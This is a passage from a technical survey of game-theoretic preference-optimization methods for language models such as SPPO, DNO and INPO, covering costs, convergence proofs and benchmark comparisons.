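By the third iteration, the policy was learning mostly from its own answers, so it was doing more than copying GPT-4-Turbo. But the counts overstate this shift, because a policy answer needed a lead of only one point over the gold response to win, while the gold response needed two. GPT-4-Turbo's scores also determined the winner of every pair in the table, so its influence through scoring never declined, even as its own answers lost more often.

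Wu and colleagues are right that DNO-Prct is iterative DPO with a strong teacher. Rosset and colleagues argue plausibly that such an algorithm can approximate self-play, but their filter and rubric both take it away from the conditions where that argument works. One could test the argument by using a pairwise judge with known cycles, training one policy with the derived loss and another with the DPO loss, and measuring how well the best opponent does against each.

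### Running costs

Tsai and colleagues published the costs of a smaller run in 2026, based on experiments from 2024. They trained 7B and 8B models for three iterations on 63,967 prompts, using four A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Each iteration took the following time:

| Stage | Hours per iteration |
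| --- | --- |
| Sampling five answers per prompt | 3–4 |
| Rating with GPT-4o | about 2 with parallel calls, otherwise 5–6 |
| Training | 6–8 |

The whole run took 35 to 45 hours. Sampling and training together used 108 to 144 GPU-hours. The run made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the gold responses and half to rate the candidates.

Tsai and colleagues give no dollar figure for the API calls. In the scaled-up run by Rosset and colleagues, rating took about 4,500 input tokens per prompt, which would come to about 290 million tokens for 64,000 prompts. Multiplying that by a current price per token gives a first estimate of the cost of rating. Output should cost less than it did for Rosset and colleagues, because Tsai and colleagues asked for scores without written justifications.

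Sampling now takes much less compute than in the original experiments. Rosset and colleagues needed 18 to 24 hours on 80 A100s to sample answers to 100,000 prompts, or at least 1,440 GPU-hours. At the rate Tsai and colleagues report, the same number of prompts would take 56 to 75 GPU-hours. Much of the difference probably comes from their use of vLLM, a fast inference program. An open-weight judge would remove the API charge for rating but would need its own GPUs, and the gold responses would still need a source.

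## What the convergence proofs guarantee

The published proofs cover idealized algorithms that use exact win rates and exact updates. Some proofs apply to the average iterate, which is the mixture of all the policies a run produces, and others to the last iterate, which is the final policy. The proofs also differ in whether the equilibrium is that of the original game or the KL-regularized one.

One identity explains most of the results. Take the ordinary self-play update, with its rescaling constant Zₜ. For any fixed policy π,

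KL(π ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π ‖ πₜ) − η · P(π ≻ πₜ) + log Zₜ

Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over π's answers shows that the update brings the policy closer to π only if η times π's win rate exceeds log Zₜ. Because a policy wins exactly half the time against itself, log Zₜ lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. The lower limit holds because the exponential function is convex, and the upper limit follows from Hoeffding's lemma.

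### SPPO: a bound for the average policy

Wu and colleagues prove that if η is of order 1/√T, the mixture of the first T policies has a duality gap of order 1/√T. The mixture picks one of the T policies at random for each answer.

They adapt a theorem that Freund and Schapire published in 1999, but the identity above gives a shorter proof. Put in the upper limit for log Zₜ and add up the T steps. The KL terms cancel except for the first and the last, and the last can't be negative, so

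η · Σ [P(π ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₁) + Tη²/8

Dividing by ηT turns the left side into π's advantage over the mixture. With the best choice of η, the result is

gap ≤ √(2K/T)

where K is the KL divergence between the strongest rival and the starting model. The strongest rival can always be a single answer, so K is minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives this answer.

Wu and colleagues note that the corresponding term in their proof is a large constant. If each token in a 500-token answer had a probability of 50%, K would be about 347, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 69,000 iterations. The largest possible gap is 1, and after three iterations the bound is below that only if the starting model already gives the strongest rival answer more than 22% of the time.

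The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning some setting of the network's weights reproduces the exact update and training finds it. The theorem covers the loss with the true log Zₜ, not the version with η/2 that Wu and colleagues trained.

### Why the last policy can move away from equilibrium

In the earlier three-answer cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of 1/3. Suppose the policy is at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Against this policy, the three answers win 51.7%, 45.0% and 53.3% of the time. One update with η = 1 moves the policy to about (0.508, 0.285, 0.207). The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises from 0.0702 to 0.0708, and the duality gap rises from 0.067 to 0.074.

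A smaller step would not have helped. When an equilibrium π\* gives every answer some probability, every policy ties with it. The reason is that π\* wins at least half the time against each answer and exactly half the time against itself, which is an average over those same answers, so none of the individual win rates can be above one half. With P(π\* ≻ πₜ) = 1/2, the identity becomes

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) = log Zₜ − η/2

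The right side is positive unless all the answers have the same win rate. For small steps, it is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, which is 0.0006 here. Near this equilibrium, a full loop at η = 1 takes about 65 updates, and each loop ends roughly a third farther from the equilibrium than the last. The mixture of all the policies can still approach the equilibrium, because the policies loop around it.

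*COMAL* (2024) criticizes earlier methods, including DNO, for imitating mirror descent, which it says converges only on average and diverges in the last iterate. That claim is too general. If one answer beats every other, the last policy converges to that answer when the steps are small enough. Hosseini and colleagues found such an answer in about three-quarters of their samples, so divergence is a risk for the remaining prompts and for any run that takes very large steps.

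### Nash-MD: a bound for the last policy

Munos and colleagues prove that the final Nash-MD policy approaches the equilibrium π\* of the regularized game:

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound requires a shrinking step size, ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), and a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for every answer. The proof has three steps, with mₜ as the blend of the current policy and the starting model:

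1. Because the blend is a weighted average of log-probabilities, KL(π\* ‖ mₜ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + ητ · [KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) − KL(mₜ ‖ π_ref)].
2. The update starts from the blend and plays against it, so the identity applies with mₜ in place of πₜ. It gives KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π\* ‖ mₜ) + η · [1/2 − P(π\* ≻ mₜ)] + 2η².
3. Adding the two inequalities turns the brackets into η · [1/2 − P_τ(π\* ≻ mₜ)], where P_τ is the payoff in the regularized game. This can't be positive, because π\* scores at least 1/2 against every policy in that game.

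What remains is

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + 2η²

and the bound follows by induction. The third step works only because the same blend appears in the penalty and in the win rate.

With a constant step size, the same inequality guarantees that the divergence shrinks by a fixed factor at each update, but only down to a floor of 2η/τ. *Unregularized Linear Convergence*, discussed below, credits Nash-MD with this kind of fast convergence. The published Nash-MD theorem guarantees slower convergence, but without a floor.

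At τ = 0.008, the value used in the summarization experiment, the bound is 125,000/(T + 1), so it takes 125,000 exact updates to guarantee a divergence of at most 1 nat. Hoeffding's lemma would replace 2η² with η²/8 and reduce the number of updates to about 7,800. The experiment's 10,000 gradient steps were not exact updates.

Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence of order 1/T for INPO, which also solves the regularized game. For both methods, the size of the penalty determines how far a rival must drift to beat the limiting policy in the original game. Since π\* scores at least 1/2 in the regularized game, dropping the penalties gives

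P(π ≻ π\*) ≤ 1/2 + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At τ = 0.008, a rival that wins 60% of the time must be at least 12.5 nats from the starting model. That is a small distance for answers of hundreds of tokens, so such rivals could easily exist despite the penalty.

### DNO: improvement over the previous policy

Rosset and colleagues rely on Swamy and colleagues' proof that the mixture of DNO's policies converges. The proof assumes exact updates. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of separate iterations to add up, but they don't prove it. They call deploying the mixture unrealistic and recommend using the policy that does best on validation data.

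Their argument for using a single policy is that each one beats the one before it. The exact update maximizes

P(π ≻ πₜ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

If the policy stayed at πₜ, this expression would equal 1/2, because πₜ ties with itself and the KL term is zero. The maximum can't be lower than that, so

P(πₜ₊₁ ≻ πₜ) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ)

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but it holds only against the previous policy. In the cycle example, the new policy beats the old one 50.11% of the time, even though it is farther from equilibrium and has a larger duality gap. When preferences are cyclic, a run can produce a long series of such wins while going in a loop.

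The inequality is still useful as a test. A developer can have the judge compare each new policy with its predecessor on held-out prompts. A win rate clearly below one half means training did not achieve the exact update. Comparing the newest policy with much older ones can then reveal a loop.

How closely does training match the exact update? Let π̂ be the policy that DNO learns in one iteration and π⁺ the exact update. Rosset and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

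E[TV(π̂, π⁺)²] ≤ O( C · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N )

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. N is the number of training pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and R limits how far any answer's log-probability may move in one iteration. The theorem again assumes realizability.

The coverage coefficient C compares the squared error in log-probability ratios on pairs with one answer from π⁺ and one from π̂ to the same error on the training pairs. C is large when the policies give answers that the data rarely contains, because training can then fit the data well and still be wrong about those answers. Suppose both policies give some answer 10% of the time, but each side of a training pair contains it only 1% of the time. In the worst case, C is then (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.01 × 0.01) = 100,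 and the run needs 100 times as much data for the same error bound. This is the theoretical reason to sample training answers from the current policy.

The bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is. If every setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights counts as a different policy, log |Π| is about 80 billion, while DNO's largest iteration had about 100,000 new pairs. The theorem applies to the derived loss, but DNO-Prct uses the DPO loss instead.

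### How later methods make the last policy converge

Self-play spirals outward because it measures win rates against the old policy. Suppose the update could use the new one:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁ | x))

The convexity argument then gives a bound in the opposite direction, log Zₜ ≤ η/2, so the divergence from an equilibrium can't grow. But πₜ₊₁ appears on both sides of the update formula. This is also the formula for the equilibrium of a regularized game with πₜ as the reference and τ = 1/η, so each such update requires solving an entire game.

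*COMAL* builds on the conceptual prox method from optimization. It solves a series of regularized games, moving the reference policy to the latest solution each time. The last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without bias from a fixed reference. In practice, developers have to stop solving each regularized game early, and the proof does not automatically cover that.

Guessing the new policy takes less computation. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the old policy and uses those win rates for the real step. In the cycle example, the trial step gives (0.508, 0.285, 0.207), as before. The real step gives about (0.507, 0.285, 0.208), and the divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0702 to 0.0697.

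*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies this method to the regularized game and proves that the last policy converges linearly, meaning that its error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof covers only tabular policies. EGPO doesn't need an inner optimization, but each update takes two rounds of sampling and judging. Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) use mirror prox, the general form of this two-step method, for Nash learning from human feedback.

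*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), or MPO, instead relies on the penalty for moving away from a reference. If α is the strength of the penalty and η is the step size, the error after k steps is of order (1/(1 + ηα))ᵏ, provided that η ≤ α/L², where L limits how sharply the payoffs respond to a change in policy. A weak penalty therefore requires small steps. With L = 1 and α = 0.008, reducing the error tenfold takes about 36,000 steps at the largest allowed step size.

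A method that converges linearly in a regularized game can converge more slowly in the original one, because the penalty has to shrink as the target gap δ does. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that MPO needs about 1/δ² steps to reach a gap of δ in the original game, and EGPO needs about 1/δ.

#### Using the average as the current policy

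Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way to turn any bound for the average into one for the last iterate. At step t, each player plays the average of all the strategies that its learning algorithm has proposed so far. The algorithm needs the win rates it would have seen had both players used its latest proposal. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover them:

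uₜ = t · ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁)

Here ūₜ lists the win rates against the opponent's average strategy, and uₜ lists those against its latest proposal. The algorithm therefore behaves exactly as it would on its own, while the strategy played is always the average.

They apply this to optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of the exponential update that counts the most recent win rates twice, using the extra count to predict the next ones. The duality gap at every step T is then on the order of (log d)/T, where d is the number of possible answers. The logarithm is essential for text because d grows exponentially with answer length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 50-token answers, log d is about 519, and their theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 21,000 steps.

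That result requires the win rate of every possible answer at every step. When each player sees only the outcome for the answer it gave, the convergence rate drops to about (d/T)^(1/5), which is useless when d is 32,000⁵⁰. The method also has to compute the running average, so it still has the storage problem that makes last-iterate convergence attractive. For language models, computing that average means storing the old policies or training a network to imitate their mixture.

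Cai and colleagues also warn against weak definitions of last-iterate convergence. An algorithm could run for T − 1 steps and then output the average of its iterates as step T, which would satisfy a guarantee that covers only the final step. They therefore ask for a bound that holds at every step without the algorithm knowing T in advance.

#### Optimistic updates without a penalty

Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights without averaging or a KL penalty. They prove that the last policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after an initial phase. Earlier work by Wei and colleagues required a unique equilibrium and had exponentially worse constants. The new proof requires η < 1/(2L), where L is the largest distance of any pairwise probability from 1/2, so any η below 1 is small enough.

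The proof also requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a positive probability, which is a much stronger condition. As shown above, every answer must then tie with that equilibrium. Over all possible texts, no competent judge satisfies this, because even a page of random characters would have to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium. The condition also fails on any prompt where one answer beats all the others. It is more plausible for a small set of good answers that beat one another in cycles.

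Even where the condition holds, convergence can be slow. The rate is proportional to ε³, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 1,000 answers, ε is at most 0.001 and ε³ is at most one billionth. Chen and colleagues say their bounds are probably not tight, but separate 2024 work by Cai, Luo and others proved that this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player. The two results are compatible because the ε³ rate depends on the game.

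Chen and colleagues ran simulations with random preference matrices, using 10 answers for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. The tabular version converged linearly in every game, whereas methods with a penalty stopped at a gap determined by the penalty's strength. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

The table sets these guarantees beside the earlier ones. In all of them the game is fixed.

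| Method | Policy that converges | Game | Guarantee | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPPO | Mixture | Original | Gap of order 1/√T | Exact updates, η of order 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | Last | Regularized | KL ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Tabular policy, shrinking η |
| MPO | Last | Regularized | Linear | η ≤ α/L² |
| EGPO | Last | Regularized | Linear | Tabular policy, two rounds per update |
| COMAL | Last | Original | Convergence | A solution to each inner game |
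| Optimistic weights, averaged | Last, itself a running average | Original | Gap of order log d/T | Win rates for all d answers |
| Optimistic weights, plain | Last | Original | Linear after an initial phase | An equilibrium that uses every answer |

### When the algorithm has to learn the game

As noted earlier, a run learns the payoffs only for the pairs it submits to the judge. Nan and colleagues prove that this can defeat INPO. They construct a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant through round T, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

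4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ))

Here n is the number of samples per round. If the starting model almost never gives an answer that matters for the equilibrium, INPO may never sample that answer.

The result depends heavily on τ. At τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.1, INPO could use more than 900 billion samples and still fail nine times in ten. At τ = 0.1, the right side is about 1.2, and the result doesn't rule out success even with a single sample. The result also concerns one deliberately difficult game, so it proves that INPO has no good general guarantee but doesn't show that INPO fails on typical prompts.

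As a remedy, Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO, June 2026), which trains a second policy to look for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game. ENPO pairs that policy's answers with answers from earlier iterations and adds a term that keeps the main policy likely to give its recent answers. They prove that ENPO does not need exponentially many samples. For a variant with additional theoretical subroutines, total regret, a measure of accumulated error, grows only with log T.

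The convergence proofs assume a finite set of policies that contains almost every exact update the algorithm might need. The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for opponents with a simpler surrogate, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

### What real training runs lack

The standard SPPO and DNO runs on chat models fall short of the theorems' conditions in several ways:

| Condition in the proofs | Typical run |
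| --- | --- |
| Thousands of iterations or more | Three iterations |
| The mixture of all policies, where only the average converges | The last policy, or the best one on validation data |
| Exact updates | One epoch of training, on a few selected answers per prompt |
| Known win rates | Estimates from about five answers, or rubric scores |
| Realizability | One network that shares its weights across all prompts |
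| A step size matched to T or τ | A fixed setting chosen by benchmark or judge score |

The number of iterations is the hardest problem to fix. With only three policies, a developer could easily deploy the mixture by sending each request to one of them at random, but the bound for three iterations guarantees almost nothing.

Inexact updates may matter even in tiny games. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, SPPO, MPO and a third method, ONPO, failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings. Each method must solve an optimization problem at every iteration, and Chen and colleagues allowed ten gradient steps for it. They suspect ten steps were too few, but even with ten, the methods took 3 to 10 times as long to run as those that don't have to solve such a problem. A language model's updates are far harder to solve than those of a 10-answer game. But these games were random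 and cyclic, so the failures don't show that SPPO would do badly where one answer clearly wins.

The proofs therefore support the direction of the updates much more than the quality of any finished model. A win rate measured against trained opponents and earlier checkpoints is better evidence about a particular run than a theorem about its algorithm.

### From the judge's equilibrium to people's preferences

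All these theorems concern the game that the judge defines. Suppose the judge's probability is within ε of the true share of people on every pair of answers. A win rate between two policies is an average over pairs, so it is also off by at most ε. A policy with a duality gap of g under the judge then satisfies

win rate under people's preferences ≥ 1/2 − g/2 − ε

against every rival. With a perfect algorithm, g is zero and the policy loses at most ε of its worst-case win rate.

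The condition has to hold for every pair of answers, including pairs nobody has labeled. If a judge outputs 0.95 on a single pair where people split 60 to 40, ε is at least 0.35 and the guaranteed win rate is at most 15%.

Developers usually measure the preference model's average accuracy on a test set, but a small average error gives no such bound. If the model overrates an answer that rarely appears in the test set, the average error barely changes, yet the equilibrium may put all its probability on that answer.

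The average error on test pairs bounds the error in a win rate if the policies stay close to the data. If the two answers in each test pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, and neither the policy nor its rival makes any answer more than c times as likely as it is under that distribution, the error in their win rate is at most c² times the average error. For an average error of 0.02, the bound is 0.18 at c = 3. At c = 10 it is 2, which is uninformative because a win rate can't be off by more than 1. Training can easily exceed these values of c, since raising an answer's log-probability by only 10 nats makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A KL penalty helps keep the policy close to the data, but it limits the average change, not the change for each answer.

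### The equilibrium under a perfect judge

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the judge's equilibrium would be a good policy if the judge matched people's preferences exactly. The paper proves one favorable result and one unfavorable one.

The favorable result is that when a game's payoff is the plain win probability, its equilibrium uses only answers from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group by majority vote. This property is called Smith consistency, and Shi and colleagues derive the conditions under which a game has it. To prove it for the plain win probability, suppose an equilibrium sometimes gave answers from outside the set. If it gave only such answers, any member of the set would beat it. Otherwise, consider a rival that keeps the equilibrium's answers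 from inside the set, in the same proportions, and drops the rest. The rival ties with the part it kept and beats the part it dropped, so it wins more than half the time, which is impossible against an equilibrium.

The equilibrium therefore never gives an answer that loses to every member of the Smith set. If one answer beats all the others, the set contains only that answer. If the preferences form one large cycle, the set may contain every answer, in which case this property doesn't rule out any of them.

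Shi and colleagues' unfavorable result concerns preference matching, where a policy gives answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a matching policy would give A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A every time, so the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. Changing the payoff can't fix this in general, because they prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a chosen target policy, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

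A KL penalty softens the outcome, but it doesn't generally make the probability of each answer match the share of people who prefer it. If two answers are equally likely under the starting model, the regularized equilibrium gives A with probability σ((p − 1/2)/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer A and τ is the penalty strength. Matching would require τ ≈ 0.25 for p = 0.6 and τ ≈ 0.18 for p = 0.9, so no single τ works for both prompts.

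## Measuring the benchmark gains

The proofs guarantee little about a run of three iterations, so the practical case for these methods rests on benchmark scores. Most papers report the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the evaluator in every row below, and the scores are percentages:

| Method | Starting model | Judge in training | LC before | LC after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
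| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 17.11 | 28.53 | 11.4 |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 22.92 | 38.77 | 15.9 |
| S-SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 17.11 | 30.84 | 13.7 |
| S-SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 22.92 | 40.95 | 18.0 |
| DNO-Prct | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.76 | 22.59 | 11.8 |
| DNO-Prct, ten times the prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.76 | 33.05 | 22.3 |
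| INPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 8B pairwise model | 16.0 | 42.6 | 26.6 |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B pairwise model | 24.8 | 41.8 | 17.0 |

These gains are too large to be sampling error. In Tsai and colleagues' evaluations, the standard error of a raw win rate over the benchmark's 805 prompts was at most 1.9 points. AlpacaEval also reports a standard error for the LC win rate, which never exceeded 0.26 in their runs, but it measures only how well the regression fits, so it can't be used to tell whether two policies differ.

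Comparing one row with another is much less reliable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, scores 22.92% in the SPPO experiments, 24.8% in INPO's and 28.31% in a second evaluation by Chen and colleagues in the S-SPPO paper. They scored their final Llama policy under two evaluator settings, both based on GPT-4 Turbo, and got 40.95% and 47.46%. The average answer length is identical both times, so they probably scored the same answers twice, which would mean the settings alone caused the 6.5-point difference. When both methods are scored with the second setting, S-SPPO leads SPPO by 2.7 points on Llama and 1.2 on Mistral.

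### SPPO on three benchmarks

Wu and colleagues measured all the Mistral scores below and the Llama scores on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues measured the released Llama policies on the other two benchmarks.

| Policy | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, start | 17.11 | 12.6 | 7.51 |
| SPPO iteration 1 | 24.79 | 18.7 | 7.21 |
| SPPO iteration 2 | 26.89 | 20.4 | 7.49 |
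| SPPO iteration 3 | 28.53 | 23.3 | 7.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO iteration 1 | 31.73 | 31.0 | 8.01 |
| SPPO iteration 2 | 35.15 | 30.1 | 7.97 |
| SPPO iteration 3 | 38.77 | 29.8 | 7.93 |

Mistral's scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose with every iteration, with the largest gain in the first. Its MT-Bench score ended 0.08 higher than it started, which is too small a change to interpret with 80 questions.

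On Llama, the last two iterations added 7 points on AlpacaEval and nothing on the other benchmarks. The 1.2-point fall on Arena-Hard is well within the error for 500 prompts, which is about 2 points for a single score, though Chen and colleagues call it a "severe performance collapse". The lack of any gain is more interesting, because it means those iterations changed the policy in a way that AlpacaEval's evaluator rewarded but Arena-Hard's did not.

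On AlpacaEval, the final Llama SPPO policy scores higher than Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.4%) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3%). The best INPO policy also beats Claude 3 Opus there, 42.6% to 40.5%, but on Arena-Hard it scores 37.8% and Claude 3 Opus scores 60.4%. An 8B model's lead over a much larger one on AlpacaEval is therefore poor evidence that it is the better model.

Recent papers still use older models. S-SPPO, published in 2026, starts from the same two models as SPPO, and Tsai and colleagues did not re-run any of their 2024 experiments on newer ones. These results don't show how much the methods would improve a current model, which has already had far more preference training than Mistral-7B.

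### SPPO against iterative DPO

Training on 60,000 prompts with a useful preference model should improve results under any reasonable method. To measure how much the game-theoretic loss adds, Wu and colleagues trained their own iterative DPO and IPO policies with the same Mistral model, prompts and preference model, changing the loss and tuning each method separately. They also evaluated Snorkel's released model, which was trained from the same starting model with three rounds of iterative DPO using PairRM.

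| Run | LC, iteration 1 | LC, iteration 2 | LC, iteration 3 | Final raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 31.02 |
| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 23.39 |
| Iterative IPO, Wu and colleagues | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 22.47 |
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel | – | – | 26.39 | 30.22 |

SPPO finishes 6.2 points above the first DPO run but only 2.1 above Snorkel's. The two DPO runs finish 4.1 points apart, so the result depended more on who ran DPO than on whether the loss was SPPO's or the better DPO run's. Even when the first DPO run is scored at its best iteration, it trails Snorkel's by 2.2 points, about the same as SPPO's lead over Snorkel's. SPPO's lead is also about one standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations.

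Wu and colleagues' DPO run also looks weak on MT-Bench, where it ends at 7.09, below the starting model's 7.51. Snorkel's model scores 7.58 and SPPO 7.59. On Arena-Hard, SPPO leads Snorkel's model 23.3% to 20.7%, again a gap of about one standard error. The SPPO paper reports IPO's best LC win rate as 25.45% in the text, but the highest value in its results table is 23.78%.

SPPO may still have a real advantage in being easier to keep stable over several rounds. After one iteration, models trained with the three losses score within about a point of each other. The gap grows later because SPPO keeps improving while the other two decline. Snorkel's result shows that three rounds of DPO can also produce good results, so the decline isn't inherent to the DPO loss.

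Much of the benefit is available from PairRM without further training of the starting model. Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from that model and returned the one PairRM ranked highest. This raised the LC win rate from 17.11% to 22.45%, nearly half of SPPO's gain.

### Other comparisons of losses

The strongest result for a game-theoretic loss comes from the INPO experiments, which trained three methods with the same 8B pairwise judge. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval LC win rate, then the Arena-Hard score:

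| Policy | From the supervised model | From Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 16.0 / 10.2 | 24.8 / 21.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 / 29.6 | 35.4 / 37.1 |
| SPPO | 32.8 / 29.2 | 39.2 / 37.9 |
| INPO | 42.6 / 37.8 | 41.8 / 42.5 |

SPPO leads iterative DPO by about 4 points on AlpacaEval and is level with it on Arena-Hard. INPO leads DPO by 14 points on AlpacaEval and 8 on Arena-Hard when training starts from the supervised model, and by 6 and 5 when it starts from the instruct model. However, the tuning was uneven, because INPO's step-size parameter was chosen by a search over five values, while the DPO and SPPO runs followed those methods' public implementations.

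INPO's handling of cyclic preferences probably doesn't explain its win either. A second set of runs from the supervised model replaced the pairwise judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot represent cycles, and INPO still beat iterative DPO, 37.6% to 28.3%. Removing INPO's pull toward the starting model lowered its score by only 2.2 points in that setting, so the squared loss and the better tuning more likely explain most of the lead.

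A method can score high without a game formulation. Tsai and colleagues point to SimPO, an offline method that assumes each answer has a single score. It took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, higher than SPPO, S-SPPO or INPO reached from the same model in the first table. The training data differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

The largest controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), found little difference between losses. It covers about 240 runs with eight algorithms and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, up to 7 billion parameters, and includes 20 variants of DPO with five random seeds each. The choice of loss changed scores by about 1 percentage point, the training paradigm by about 10, and model size by about 50. The ranking of algorithms also reversed between model sizes, between tasks, and between strict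 and flexible matching of the same answers.

That experiment used synthetic preferences and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so human labels or sampled answers could produce a different ranking. Its results still make a lead of 10 points or more from one loss look surprising, and such a lead needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

### What produced DNO's gain

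Rosset and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate the effects of the teacher, the preference pairs and the repeated sampling. These include SPIN, which skips the judge and labels the teacher's answer as better than every answer from the policy. DNO-Restrictive uses the judge but keeps only the pairs in which the teacher's answer won. DNO-Lookahead collects the pairs from all three DNO iterations, shuffles them and trains the original model on them in a single pass.

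| Training | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval raw | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orca-2.5, start | 10.76 | 6.99 | 6.88 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4-Turbo's answers | 11.62 | 7.96 | 6.92 |
| SPIN | 16.18 | 16.13 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Lookahead | 18.58 | 18.28 | 7.70 |
| Offline DPO | 19.49 | 18.22 | 7.38 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61 | 19.21 | 7.46 |
| DNO-Prct | 22.59 | 24.97 | 7.48 |

Copying the teacher's answers added less than a point, which is further evidence that DNO did more than imitate GPT-4-Turbo. But offline DPO, which never samples from the policy, scored 19.49%, achieving about three-quarters of DNO's gain. Sampling new answers in each iteration seems to add 3 or 4 points, judging by the results for offline DPO and DNO-Lookahead.

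Rosset and colleagues consider it essential to let the policy's own answers beat the teacher's. The raw win rate supports this, since the full method leads DNO-Restrictive by 5.8 points, but the length-controlled lead is only 1.0 point. On MT-Bench, DNO-Lookahead scores highest and SPIN scores above DNO, though these differences are small for a benchmark of that size.

The run with ten times the prompts is limited evidence that more data helps. After three iterations and about 300,000 prompts, its LC win rate was 21.81%, slightly below the 22.59% that the main run reached with 60,000. It rose to 33.05% over the next three iterations. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of iterations matters more than the number of prompts in each, but they didn't test this thoroughly. The MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97 over the whole run.

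Measuring from the starting score of 10.76% also overstates DNO's gain. Orca-2.5 had that score after one epoch of supervised training, and two more epochs of the same training raised it to 15.90% without any preference data. Measured from 15.90%, the gain is 6.7 points for the main run and 17.2 for the larger one.

### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues, then at the chip-design software company Synopsys, published their re-implementation of DNO-Prct in November 2026. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

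They kept AlpacaEval's instructions but changed the baseline models to GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, and used GPT-4o as the evaluator, so their scores are not comparable with those in the first table.

| Policy | LC against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4-0613 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, start | 31.71 | 49.64 |
| DNO iteration 1 | 39.01 | 61.44 |
| DNO iteration 2 | 41.57 | 64.87 |
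| DNO iteration 3 | 45.32 | 70.18 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02 | 66.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for comparison | 41.40 | 55.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, start | 6.77 | 18.40 |
| DNO iteration 1 | 9.94 | 33.62 |
| DNO iteration 2 | 13.62 | 38.67 |
| DNO iteration 3 | 18.44 | 38.20 |
| Offline DPO | 7.05 | 23.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, for comparison | 23.09 | 41.78 |

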